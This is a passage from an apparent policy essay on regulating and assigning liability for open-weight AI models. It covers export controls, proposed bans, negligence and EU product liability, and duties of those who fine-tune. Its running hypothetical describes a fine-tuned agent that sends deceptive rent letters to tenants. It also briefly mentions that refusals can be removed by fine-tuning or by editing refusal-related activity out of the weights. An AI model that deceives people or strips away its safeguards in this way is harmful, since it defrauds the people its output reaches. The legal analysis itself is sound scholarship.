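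Even a duty to publish test results might also be challenged in court. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and describes California as an early test case. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

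### Where export controls can reach

The US Commerce Department can restrict a technology by requiring a licence to send it abroad. In January 2025 it issued a rule requiring one for the weights of some advanced models. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, the rule excluded open-weight models, as well as closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *The Open Weight Paradox* likens this to guarding a factory whose blueprints are online. The government rescinded the rule in May 2025.

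In June 2026 the department used its powers against two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic received notice on 12 June that it needed a licence to export them to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

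The legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds: a 2018 statute on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence for particular exports. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply.

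The department lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Still, the order had an immediate effect because Anthropic could switch the models off, which it couldn't have done with published weights.

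Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints, where a government can enforce them. The supply of chips may be one. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes a November rule that restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) presents the rule as an attempt to limit China's remote access to advanced computing.

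Such a rule might delay the next Chinese model, but it can't withdraw the one already released or make either model comply better with the law. According to an article in Just Security, export controls may gain some time but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

### Could a government ban a model?

MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea" but proposes banning any model, open or closed, that fails a mandatory safety assessment. The usual objection is that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a host like Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud company's servers, and American law can reach both. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes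 export controls but agrees that firms providing access to models are often best placed to stop abuse.

Whether this would be enough depends on who causes the harm. A gang that wants a model for fraud could find a banned one on an obscure site and run it on its own chip. The property firm in the rent case probably wouldn't, because it wanted a convenient tool for collecting rent and would have picked another model if the usual hosts didn't offer the banned one. MacCarthy compares the ban to gun control and copyright law. Copyright is the closer comparison, because software is also easy to copy, yet many businesses pay for it when they could get it illegally for free.

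A host could easily recognise an exact copy of a banned file, but a modifier can alter the weights slightly and upload them under another name. The host would then need a way to tell whether the new model was a version of the banned one. A legislature would also have to decide whether a modifier who had fixed the fault could publish the result.

The US government has not restricted the release of open models. It debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against one, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). MacCarthy reports that the government's voluntary review of new models apparently excludes open-weight models. The government had not published the framework for this review by October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was unsure which models it covered.

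Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) also ask in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The June order gives other countries a strong reason to worry, because a decision in Washington cut off foreign customers of Fable 5. A hospital abroad with its own copy of an open model could have carried on as usual. That hospital would value open weights mainly because they cannot be revoked, which also makes them hard to regulate. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a possible "third stack", a set of technologies built on open models that would let middle-sized powers avoid depending on either the United States or China.

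But free weights can also create a dependency. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give away models and then sell the products and services around them.

### The capability gap and foreign supply

Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories, according to the Atlantic Council, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping publicly urged countries to embrace open-source AI. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

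Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated the gap between open and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

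The gap can be wider for particular abilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open model for cybersecurity was the Chinese GLM-5.3.

### The marginal-risk argument

Defenders of open release often argue that regulators should count only the harm a release adds:

marginal harm = harm if the developer publishes − harm if it doesn't

If people can already download an equivalent model, the marginal harm, meaning the harm added by releasing another, is close to zero. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications, analyzed marginal risks and benefits in its report on open weights.

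For example, when Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, people had already been able to download the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro for almost four weeks. Unless Ergo was unusually good at something dangerous, blocking its release would have denied criminals very little.

The argument is weaker for a model at the frontier. Suppose misuse of such a model causes harm *h* each month, and a foreign developer will publish an equivalent in three months. Keeping the first model private prevents 3*h*. This may be worth doing if the danger is cyberattack, because companies can use the three months to repair their software. The delay helps less if the danger is better-written fraudulent letters to tenants, who can't do much to prepare for them.

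### When every developer makes the argument

Suppose that ten developers each have an equally dangerous model, and that the first release will cause 100 units of harm while later ones add nothing. A developer who sees a 90% chance that somebody else will publish expects its own release to add only 10 units. If all ten reason this way and publish, they cause 100 units of harm that they could have avoided by all holding back. The chance that somebody else will publish is high partly because the other developers are using the same argument.

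Developers can also go wrong by repeating the argument as the baseline rises. Suppose each new release increases yearly harm by $10 million compared with the best model already available. Every developer can truthfully say that its contribution is small, but after ten releases the yearly harm has risen by $100 million.

A rule that bound all ten developers would solve the problem, because each would know that the others had to hold back too. A rule that bound only the American developers would help much less while Chinese developers kept publishing. MacCarthy therefore wants the United States to cooperate with China on narrow technical dangers, and to admit models to the American market only if they pass the same safety tests, wherever they come from. Such a requirement might work for companies that want American customers, but a developer that gives its weights away and seeks no business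 in the United States would have little to lose.

### Accidents are different from deliberate misuse

The marginal-risk argument is strongest for people who deliberately look for a dangerous model, because they need only one. It is weaker for firms that break the law by accident, because each firm that uses a more reliable model is less likely to do so, even if worse models are still easy to get.

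But a release duty could backfire if it raised the price of tested models or delayed them. The invented figures below show how this could happen among 10,000 firms that use open-weight agents. Each percentage is the share of firms whose agent breaks the law and hurts someone.

| Situation | Firms using American models | Firms using foreign models | Firms that cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release duty | 4,000, at 3% | 6,000, at 5% | 420 |
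| American duty, nobody switches | 4,000, at 1% | 6,000, at 5% | 340 |
| American duty, half the American models' users switch | 2,000, at 1% | 8,000, at 5% | 420 |

In the last row, the duty makes American models three times as safe but has no overall benefit, because too many firms have stopped using them. Firms would be less likely to stop if the tests were cheap and quick, or if American hosts and cloud companies were allowed to offer only models that had passed.

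The table is based on the assumption that untested foreign models follow the law less reliably than tested American ones, which may be false. In the toner-buying study, the Chinese Qwen 3.5 Flash followed the plainly worded rule more reliably than Google's Gemma when the fine was small. If foreign models follow the law just as well, switching to them does no harm.

### The industry letter

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter opposing a ban on open weights. They argue that open models let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training their own, strengthen competition, and give organisations control over their data. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that many outside researchers can look for faults in open models.

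Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to people who run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power. Hugging Face hosts the models, Meta and Mistral publish them, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz fund companies that build on them. Google and OpenAI also signed, although closed models are central to their businesses.

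Anthropic is not on the list. It sells access to closed models, so its commercial interest is roughly the opposite. According to *Responsibility follows control*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied supporting a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He does support mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Open-weight models have real benefits. Brookings' *Why Open Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* gives the example of harnesses, the software around a model that adapts it to a particular task. Anyone can build a harness for an open model, while the provider of a closed one will build only a few. Brookings also warns that banning Chinese models would invite retaliation and reduce the incentive to innovate.

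But these are mainly arguments against a ban. If a developer has to spend a month testing a model, universities and small firms get the same benefits a month later. The signatories favour rigorous evaluation, and they concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for such harms is reasonable when the maker can withdraw the product, but published weights can't be withdrawn, so the protections would come too late. The letter's comparison with open-source software is also weak, because a programmer can read source code and find the faulty line, but nobody can yet do this reliably with weights.

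### An antitrust exemption in exchange for releases

Leading American laboratories want a safe harbour from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes granting it only to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

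This would work like a release duty that developers choose to accept. It would probably be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a compulsory licence, since laboratories could decline the terms. It would also add to the supply of tested models, which an ordinary release duty might reduce. The institute expects competition between the companies that run these models to push prices towards the cost of computing, which should help the models compete with Chinese ones.

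The schedule could put pressure on the evaluators, though, because a laboratory that had promised a model by June and wanted to keep its legal protection would push hard for a pass. The proposal's term "risk evaluations" is also general, and leaves open whether the evaluators would look for ordinary lawbreaking. The safe harbour would protect the laboratories' cooperation with each other, but wouldn't excuse a developer from paying for harm its model caused.

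### Paying for safer open models

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the American government to pay for safer open models, mainly through an advance market commitment. The government would set criteria for performance and safety and promise a fixed sum to any American developer whose model met them. Hedlin thinks the commitment would cost tens of billions of dollars. Government agencies that benefit from running their own models would also favor secure American open ones, and leading laboratories could sell smaller developers the right to train on answers from the laboratories' closed models.

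Hedlin argues that if the United States abandoned open models, people elsewhere would download Chinese ones, some of which are more dangerous. A country with its own frontier open models would also find it easier to negotiate safety standards with China, because both sides would be giving something up.

Hedlin is optimistic that American researchers can develop safeguards that users can't easily remove. Nobody has done this yet, but the payments could do a lot of good even without it. The government could pay only for models that still follow the law after harmless fine-tuning. Whoever modified the model in the rent case would have had good reason to choose a free model that kept its refusals, provided it also wrote good letters.

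## Is the developer still liable after release?

People harmed by a published model may be able to sue its developer, even if no law restricted the release. In the United States they would most likely claim negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. A claimant has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

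American courts have only recently begun to hear such claims about general-purpose AI models. The suits Ramakrishnan lists are against companies such as Character Technologies and OpenAI, over chatbots the companies ran themselves. None concerns a copy that someone else downloaded and altered, so the tenants in the rent case would find no close precedent among them.

### A duty that may not cover lost money

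Developers have a general duty to take care not to cause physical injury, but a much narrower duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on an inaccurate audit report that accountants had carelessly prepared. The lender could not recover the loss from the accountants because it had no contract or other special relationship with them.

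The same rule would protect a careless developer whose agent defrauds people. Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and says intelligent-sounding things about the markets, and somebody loses money by following its tips. That person can't sue the trader. Existing negligence law doesn't distinguish between the talking parrot and a lying AI agent, though the two seem very different.

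This is a serious problem for the tenants, because the letters cost them money but did not injure them. Their distress probably wouldn't help, since negligence law compensates emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If the firm had also connected the agent to the building's heating, and the agent had turned the heating off and made a tenant ill, that tenant would have a much better claim.

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release agents whose acts would be crimes or intentional torts if a human committed them. This would cover the rent letters without making developers liable for every financial loss. A general duty not to help others commit fraud would go too far, because someone who taught a teenager to code could then be sued if the teenager used the skill to cheat people. The narrower duty seems sensible, but the tenants would have to persuade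 a court to adopt it.

### Reasonable care and predictable changes

If the court accepted that the developer owed a duty, it would ask whether the developer had been careless. A well-known test from the American judge Learned Hand compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent:

the developer is careless if cost of precaution < reduction in probability of harm × size of harm

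Suppose 5,000 firms fine-tune a model, 2% of them end up with an agent that harms people, and each of those firms' agents causes $20,000 of harm on average. The expected harm is 5,000 × 0.02 × $20,000, or $2 million. If the developer could prevent a quarter of that by testing fine-tuned copies and publishing training examples that restore refusals, refusing to spend $200,000 on those precautions would be careless by this test, because they would prevent $500,000 of harm. If only 500 firms fine-tuned the model, the same $200,000 would prevent only $50,000 of harm, and leaving out the precautions might be reasonable.

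The developer in the rent case would struggle to argue that the modification was unforeseeable. Developers know that people fine-tune open models, and Cao and colleagues showed how often harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. A developer that released its model before such results were known would have a stronger argument.

But a developer shouldn't be liable for every change that others make to its model. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly fine-tunes a copy of a model's weights to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. A court would be unlikely to hold the original developer liable unless the developer had reason to expect the university to be careless. People can use and modify a general-purpose model in so many ways that its developer can't foresee or insure against them all.

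The rent case is harder than the university case because the modifier used only lawful letters, and the weakness was in the model's own refusals. The modifier should arguably have tested the result, but the developer was better placed to know that a test was needed.

### When someone else also did wrong

The developer would probably blame the modifier for not testing the new version and the property firm for not reading the letters. That may reduce the developer's share of the blame, but it isn't a complete defence. Under a long-standing American rule, someone else's wrongdoing doesn't excuse a careless act if the risk of that wrongdoing is what made the act careless. Ramakrishnan cites a Florida case in which the court recognised that someone holding anthrax had a duty to guard against a thief using it to kill.

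Courts are more lenient about ordinary commerce. Car dealers, for example, don't have to check whether their customers have valid driving licences. A developer could reasonably argue that publishing a model that writes business letters is more like selling a car than storing anthrax.

The claim would be harder to win if a gang had deliberately removed the model's refusals. The developer could have foreseen that too, but no known safeguard would have stopped a determined gang, so the victims would have to argue that publishing the model at all was careless. The tenants have the more modest argument that a warning or some extra training examples could have prevented an accident.

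Ramakrishnan leaves open how far developers should be liable for misuse and modification, but calls it indefensible to say they should never be liable. Strict liability would go too far, though. If a model taught someone to code so well that they could hack into a crypto wallet, its developer would have to pay for the theft. Developers would have a reason to withhold useful abilities, since they would bear all the costs of misuse but receive only part of the benefits those abilities bring.

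State legislatures have tried both to hold developers liable and to protect them. California has barred defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, although a developer could presumably still argue that someone else had changed the model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* lists California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont among the places that have sought to codify or expand developers' liability for misuse or modification. Another California law, which covers age checks, gives some protection to open-source projects.

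### Proving what caused the loss

The tenants would also have to show that the developer's carelessness caused their loss, not just that its model wrote the letters. If the developer was careless in not testing fine-tuned copies, the tenants would have to show that testing would probably have prevented the loss.

Suppose there was an 80% chance that the modifier would have read a warning and used the developer's extra training examples, and a 90% chance that the examples would then have prevented the false letters. The combined chance is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, above the 50% a civil claimant normally has to exceed. If the chances were 60% and 70%, the combined chance would be 42%, and the claim would fail.

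Nobody could calculate these figures precisely for a real case. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil therefore argues for strict liability, under which the tenants wouldn't have to prove that a particular failure caused their loss. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the rules when proof is difficult. For example, they often presume that people would have followed a proper warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

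Victims must also prove which model was involved. A company that runs its own model can keep records of how customers use it, while someone running a downloaded copy may keep none. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to prefer open release, since harm is then harder to trace to them. Negligence law partly offsets this, because choosing a riskier kind of release without good reason may itself be careless.

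### Is a published model a product?

Product liability lets people claim compensation for harm caused by defective products, sometimes without proving carelessness. American courts haven't resolved whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court held that a chatbot was a product, but the parties later agreed to settle.

Even if a model is a product, product liability rules apply only to its sale or commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks they almost certainly don't cover weights that a developer publishes without a commercial motive. They might cover weights that a company gives away to promote its other business, as when a cloud company publishes a model to attract customers to its servers. Liability for negligence doesn't depend on whether the release was commercial.

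California's standard jury instructions are quite favourable to claimants in some design-defect claims. Once a claimant shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. A developer could easily justify leaving out the most tamper-resistant defence in TamperBench, because it made the model much less capable.

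Releasing the model without testing it would be harder to justify, but a question about design may distract the jury from the failure to test. Ramakrishnan also notes that developers find a model's weights through an automated search rather than designing them. In an ordinary negligence claim, the jury can ask directly whether the developer tested enough.

California law also protects the maker of a sound component when another company builds it into a defective product. The developer would say that its model was sound when published. The tenants could answer that if training on a few thousand ordinary letters can undo a model's refusals, the model was defective from the start. But product liability mainly covers injury and property damage, so they would again struggle to recover lost money.

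### The European rules from 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces its 1985 product liability rules. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Cyber Laws, a website that summarises the directive, says it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The directive therefore seems unlikely to cover gpt-oss-120b as OpenAI published it in August 2025.

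The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It counts software as a product, whether people store it on a device or use it through the cloud, and it treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It doesn't count information or "the mere source code of software" as a product. A developer might argue that a file of weights is just information, but that argument seems weak because people download the file to run it.

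The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. Posting software on an open repository doesn't count as commercial activity, but charging for it does. So does supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A university that published a model for research would normally be exempt.

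It is less clear how the exemption applies to a company that gives away weights to attract customers. According to the directive's recitals, a product supplied free of charge can still be part of a commercial activity, such as a sponsorship campaign. The exemption is for software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute. A model released with restrictions on its use, or without the code used to make it, might not qualify at all.

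A manufacturer that builds an exempt model into a commercial product can be liable for the model's defects, but the model's developer can't. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the maker of a non-exempt component can also be liable if a defect in the component made the final product defective and the product's manufacturer controlled the integration.

Liability also depends heavily on whether the developer still controls the model. Under the directive, a product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. This fits a phone or a closed model well, but the developer of an open-weight model can publish an update without being able to install it on anyone's copy. On a literal reading, being able to publish an update might be enough for control, even over copies the developer can't reach. A court might reasonably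 decide that control requires more.

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. The original developer could still be liable if its model was defective before the change.

Courts decide whether a product is defective by asking how safe the public is entitled to expect it to be, taking into account any reasonably foreseeable use. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This may have been meant for products that learn by themselves, but the tenants could argue that a model intended for fine-tuning is similar.

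Even so, most of the tenants would get nothing under the directive, because purely financial loss doesn't count as damage. A tenant whose distress became a medically certified illness might have a claim. The others would have to rely on national laws on fraud or negligence, which the directive leaves in place.

### Should developers be immune if the model is free?

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that developers shouldn't escape liability just because their models are open. Choi thinks the case for exempting them depends on a discredited theory of charitable immunity. Under that theory, charities didn't have to pay for harm they carelessly caused, because they were doing good. Modern American law generally holds charities to the same standard of care as everyone else, though some statutes protect particular volunteers or donations.

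In *Tainted Source Code*, an earlier article on ordinary software, Choi (2025) compares free code with donated food and blood. Society badly needs both donations, but the law doesn't excuse all careless donors. Food donors usually have to avoid gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or at least act in good faith. For donated blood, the standard is ordinary or professional negligence, depending on the state. Choi thinks blood is probably the closer comparison for software, because good maintainers are scarce and experts don't agree on how to make it safe. Choi says the reasoning extends in principle to open-weight models.

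The choice of standard could decide the rent case. Under ordinary negligence, a jury can find that a whole industry has been careless. Under professional negligence, as in medical malpractice, the jury compares the defendant's conduct with the accepted practice of the profession. Since few open-weight developers have reported testing modified copies, the developer in the rent case could argue that it did no worse than its competitors. A gross negligence standard would probably protect it too, unless it knew that the model's refusals were fragile and didn't disclose this.

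Choi considers two further arguments for immunity. The first is that open-source software is too valuable to society to risk discouraging. Choi answers that the law requires care in other valuable activities too, and that many open-source projects suffer from too many poor contributions rather than a shortage of contributions. The second is that publishing code is free speech. Choi accepts this for genuine academic publication, but not for code that people can readily run outside research.

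Open-source licences usually say the software comes "as is" and limit the developer's liability. These terms may prevent a claim by the modifier or the property firm, who accepted the licence, but the tenants never agreed to it.

Choi's argument against immunity seems right, particularly because many of the strongest open models come from large companies rather than volunteers. But the tenants would still have to prove that a particular developer was careless.

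### Knowledge and control

Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that legal duties should reflect "an actor's actual knowledge and control", and objects to laws that broadly require developers to monitor what others do with their software.

Slater's main example is a 2025 California law that requires providers of operating systems to ask for users' ages and pass an age range to apps. This might work for Apple or Microsoft, but some volunteer projects have no user accounts. Legislators revised the rules to exclude from the definition of "provider" anyone who distributes a system under a licence that allows people to copy, redistribute and modify it. The change protects open-source developers from a duty that many of them couldn't carry out, but it doesn't protect them from claims for careless work.

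Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, takes a similar view in *Responsibility follows control*, which compares AI with cars. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Each rule applies to whoever makes a particular decision. For AI, the original developer would be responsible for its testing and its decision to release the model, and the company that builds a product for the permissions it gives an agent.

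This is closer to Choi's position than it may seem. The developer in the rent case didn't choose the modifier's letters or connect the agent to the firm's email, but it controlled its own testing and documentation. Under Buytaert's principle, it could be responsible for failing to discover or mention that ordinary fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals, but it wouldn't be responsible for the firm's decision to let an agent write to tenants unsupervised.

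Slater's emphasis on actual knowledge could lead to a different result, because a developer that never tested a fine-tuned copy didn't know about the weakness. Negligence depends on what the developer should have known, so ignorance is no defence if a careful developer would have looked for the weakness. That is the better rule for a predictable modification, because otherwise developers could protect themselves by not testing. But Slater is writing mainly about duties to control other people's use of software, and might well accept a duty to test one's own model.

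### Warnings and corrections after release

A developer may have to act on what it learns after publishing a model. American product liability law has an established duty of this kind, the post-sale duty to warn. Under an influential 1998 restatement of the law, which not every state follows, a seller may have to warn people if it knows or should know that its product poses a substantial risk. Courts also consider whether the seller can identify the people at risk, whether those people are probably unaware of the risk, whether a warning could reach them and be useful, and whether the risk justifies the expense of warning them.

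For open weights, the difficult part is identifying who has a copy. A carmaker can usually find its customers through registration records, but a developer that releases a model on a public download page may have no list of who downloaded it. The rule could discourage developers from keeping such a list, since a developer that can't identify its users has a better excuse for not warning them. A statute could prevent this by requiring developers to offer a mailing list for safety notices and to publish every notice on the model's download page.

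Drupal's security team shows how such a system can work. When someone privately reports a flaw, the team keeps it secret while preparing a fix, then releases the fix with a public notice telling website owners to upgrade. Secrecy makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it would make less sense if a developer learned that business letters weakened its model's refusals, because modifiers could start testing their own copies as soon as they heard.

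Correcting a model is also harder than correcting a website. The modifier in the rent case would have to fine-tune the new version on the same letters, test it again and replace the copy on the host. The developer could make this easier by publishing the training examples that restore refusals, because the modifier might be able to train the existing copy on them.

The developer should probably also remove a seriously flawed model from its own download page, or at least put the warning there. Removing the model wouldn't affect existing copies, but continuing to offer it after learning of the danger could be a new act of carelessness. American law doesn't generally require a seller to recall a product unless the government orders a recall or the seller has volunteered to carry one out.

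Developers can also report incidents to a regulator, which can warn other developers and look for patterns across incidents. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report certain serious incidents, but the model in the rent case would probably be too small for the law to cover.

Liability can make developers less willing to look for problems. Ramakrishnan warns that a company that investigates a risk may create evidence that victims can later use against it. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check that developers investigate properly, rather than relying on lawsuits alone.

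In the rent case, the developer's position would change when the first tenant complained to it. Until then, it could say it knew nothing about the modified copy. After the complaint, it could test the copy, tell the modifier and the host what it found, and post a warning for anyone else fine-tuning the model on similar letters. If it ignored the complaint and the firm's agent kept writing for another four months, tenants who received the later letters would have a stronger argument that the developer had been careless. They would still have to persuade the court that the developer's duty of care covered lost money.

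## Does the duty pass to those who modify or host the model?

The developer in the rent case could not control the altered copy, but the modifier and the host could, so a law could put duties on them too. The law would need to specify which changes make a modifier responsible, because people frequently alter open models, often in trivial ways.

### The European computing-power test

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", who is normally the developer. The Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) takes the view that modifiers become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign is that the modification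 took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The Commission reasons that this much training will probably change a model noticeably and use a lot of new data, which regulators and other companies may need to know about. It made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing power. An earlier draft used a fixed figure of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran.

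The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the threshold at which a modifier becomes a provider. In its FAQ, it says this happens "only in exceptional circumstances" and that its guidelines don't bind the courts.

The Commission may also revise the computing-power thresholds. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of them among the Commission's plans for the year. A later FAQ from the EU's AI Office, described in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, also considers who has operational control over the resulting system. The one-third figure appears unchanged.

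### What the threshold misses

Suppose the model in the rent case has 20 billion weights and the developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, the training took 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and a third of that is 4 × 10²³. The modifier has 5,000 letters of about 400 tokens each and trains on them three times over, for 6 million tokens in all:

6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10⁶) = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

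The threshold is more than 550,000 times the computing power the fine-tuning used. To reach it, the modifier would have needed to train the model on nearly 2.8 billion letters. If the modifier couldn't find out or estimate how much computing power the original model took, the threshold under the guidelines would be a third of 10²³ operations, still about 46,000 times what the fine-tuning used.

A small amount of further training can weaken a model's refusals, as Cao and colleagues showed on one model with 1,600 ordinary examples. Some people remove refusals without further training, by finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and editing it out of the weights.

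The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still treat a modification that uses less compute as significant. Its case would be strongest for a model that already poses systemic risk, because removing the refusals could greatly increase that risk. The case would be harder to make for an ordinary model, because a modification that makes an agent lie to tenants doesn't make the model more general or more capable.

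Even if the modifier became a provider, it wouldn't have to do much about the letters. Its duties would cover only the modification. If it offered the new version free under an open licence, and the model posed no systemic risk, it would mainly need a copyright policy and a training-data summary, as the developer of an exempt model does.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not specify who must ensure that a smaller modification complies with the Act. The law firm takes this to imply that the original provider must. For an open-weight model, that would leave the duty with a developer that may not know the modified copy exists.

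### Testing the original against the modified copy

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third threshold but also treating a modifier as a provider if its change created a major risk. The modifier would look for such risks by "consequence scanning", which means working out whom the new version could affect, how it might fail, how serious and likely each failure would be, and whether anyone would notice.

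Under one approach, fine-tuning a model on well-chosen industrial data would usually raise no concern, but fine-tuning it on hate speech would. Removing refusals by changing the weights would normally make someone a provider, however little computing power it took. Its proponents considered treating all fine-tuning as a substantial change until tests showed otherwise, but thought many small firms couldn't manage the testing.

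They also want modifiers to have some duties, but fewer than a provider has. A modifier who made a substantial change would have to evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change. One who made a minor change would have to do the scan, keep some documentation and take ordinary care under tort law.

Hacker and Holweg call their wider scheme federated compliance because it divides the work among companies that know different things. The developer tests the original model in general conditions. The modifier repeats those tests on the new version, looks at the differences, and also tests the new version for its intended use.

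Suppose both versions of the rent model carry out 200 tasks in which lying would bring in money. If the original lies in one task and the modified version in 40, the fine-tuning is the likely cause and the modifier is responsible. If both lie in about 40, the developer is responsible. If the original lies in 20 and the modified version in 40, the developer and the modifier have both contributed, and a victim might be able to claim the whole loss from either.

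This method suits open-weight models well because anyone can download the original for comparison while it remains available. Hacker and Holweg also propose a voluntary repository of original models. If a developer hadn't deposited its model there, a new statute could create a presumption that the fault lay in the original until the developer showed otherwise.

However, the comparison could excuse the developer too easily. The original model in the rent case would pass, but it may have been so fragile that almost any harmless fine-tuning would have made it lie. A fairer test would add another copy, fine-tuned on different harmless data. If that copy lied too, the developer should share the responsibility. Hacker and Holweg accept that a developer can be liable for failing to warn of limitations it knows about.

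A consequence scan might also have missed the problem, because the modifier would have looked at a few thousand lawful business letters and seen nothing alarming. To catch it, the modifier would need to test the new model, as part of the scan, on tasks where its output might be deceptive.

Hacker and Holweg want to use the same test to decide when a modifier becomes a manufacturer under the EU's new product liability directive. The Commission's guidelines apply only to the AI Act, so a court could hold that a modification that took little compute was substantial under the directive. That wouldn't help tenants who only lost money.

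### Liability based on control

In *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, Zhang (2026) argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as an ordinary way of using a model. Fine-tuning changes how the model behaves and what risks it poses, so Zhang would base liability on who controls that change.

The modifier would owe a duty of care throughout fine-tuning, and separate rules would govern liability for the data. Courts would use an objective standard to decide whether the modifier should have foreseen a new ability, so not having thought of it would be no defence. Modifiers would also have to disclose risks and keep records.

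In the rent case, the rules on data might not help the tenants much, because all the letters were lawful. The objective standard would help them more, since published research already shows that harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals. The records would also help more, because the tenants need to know what the modifier trained on and whether it tested the result.

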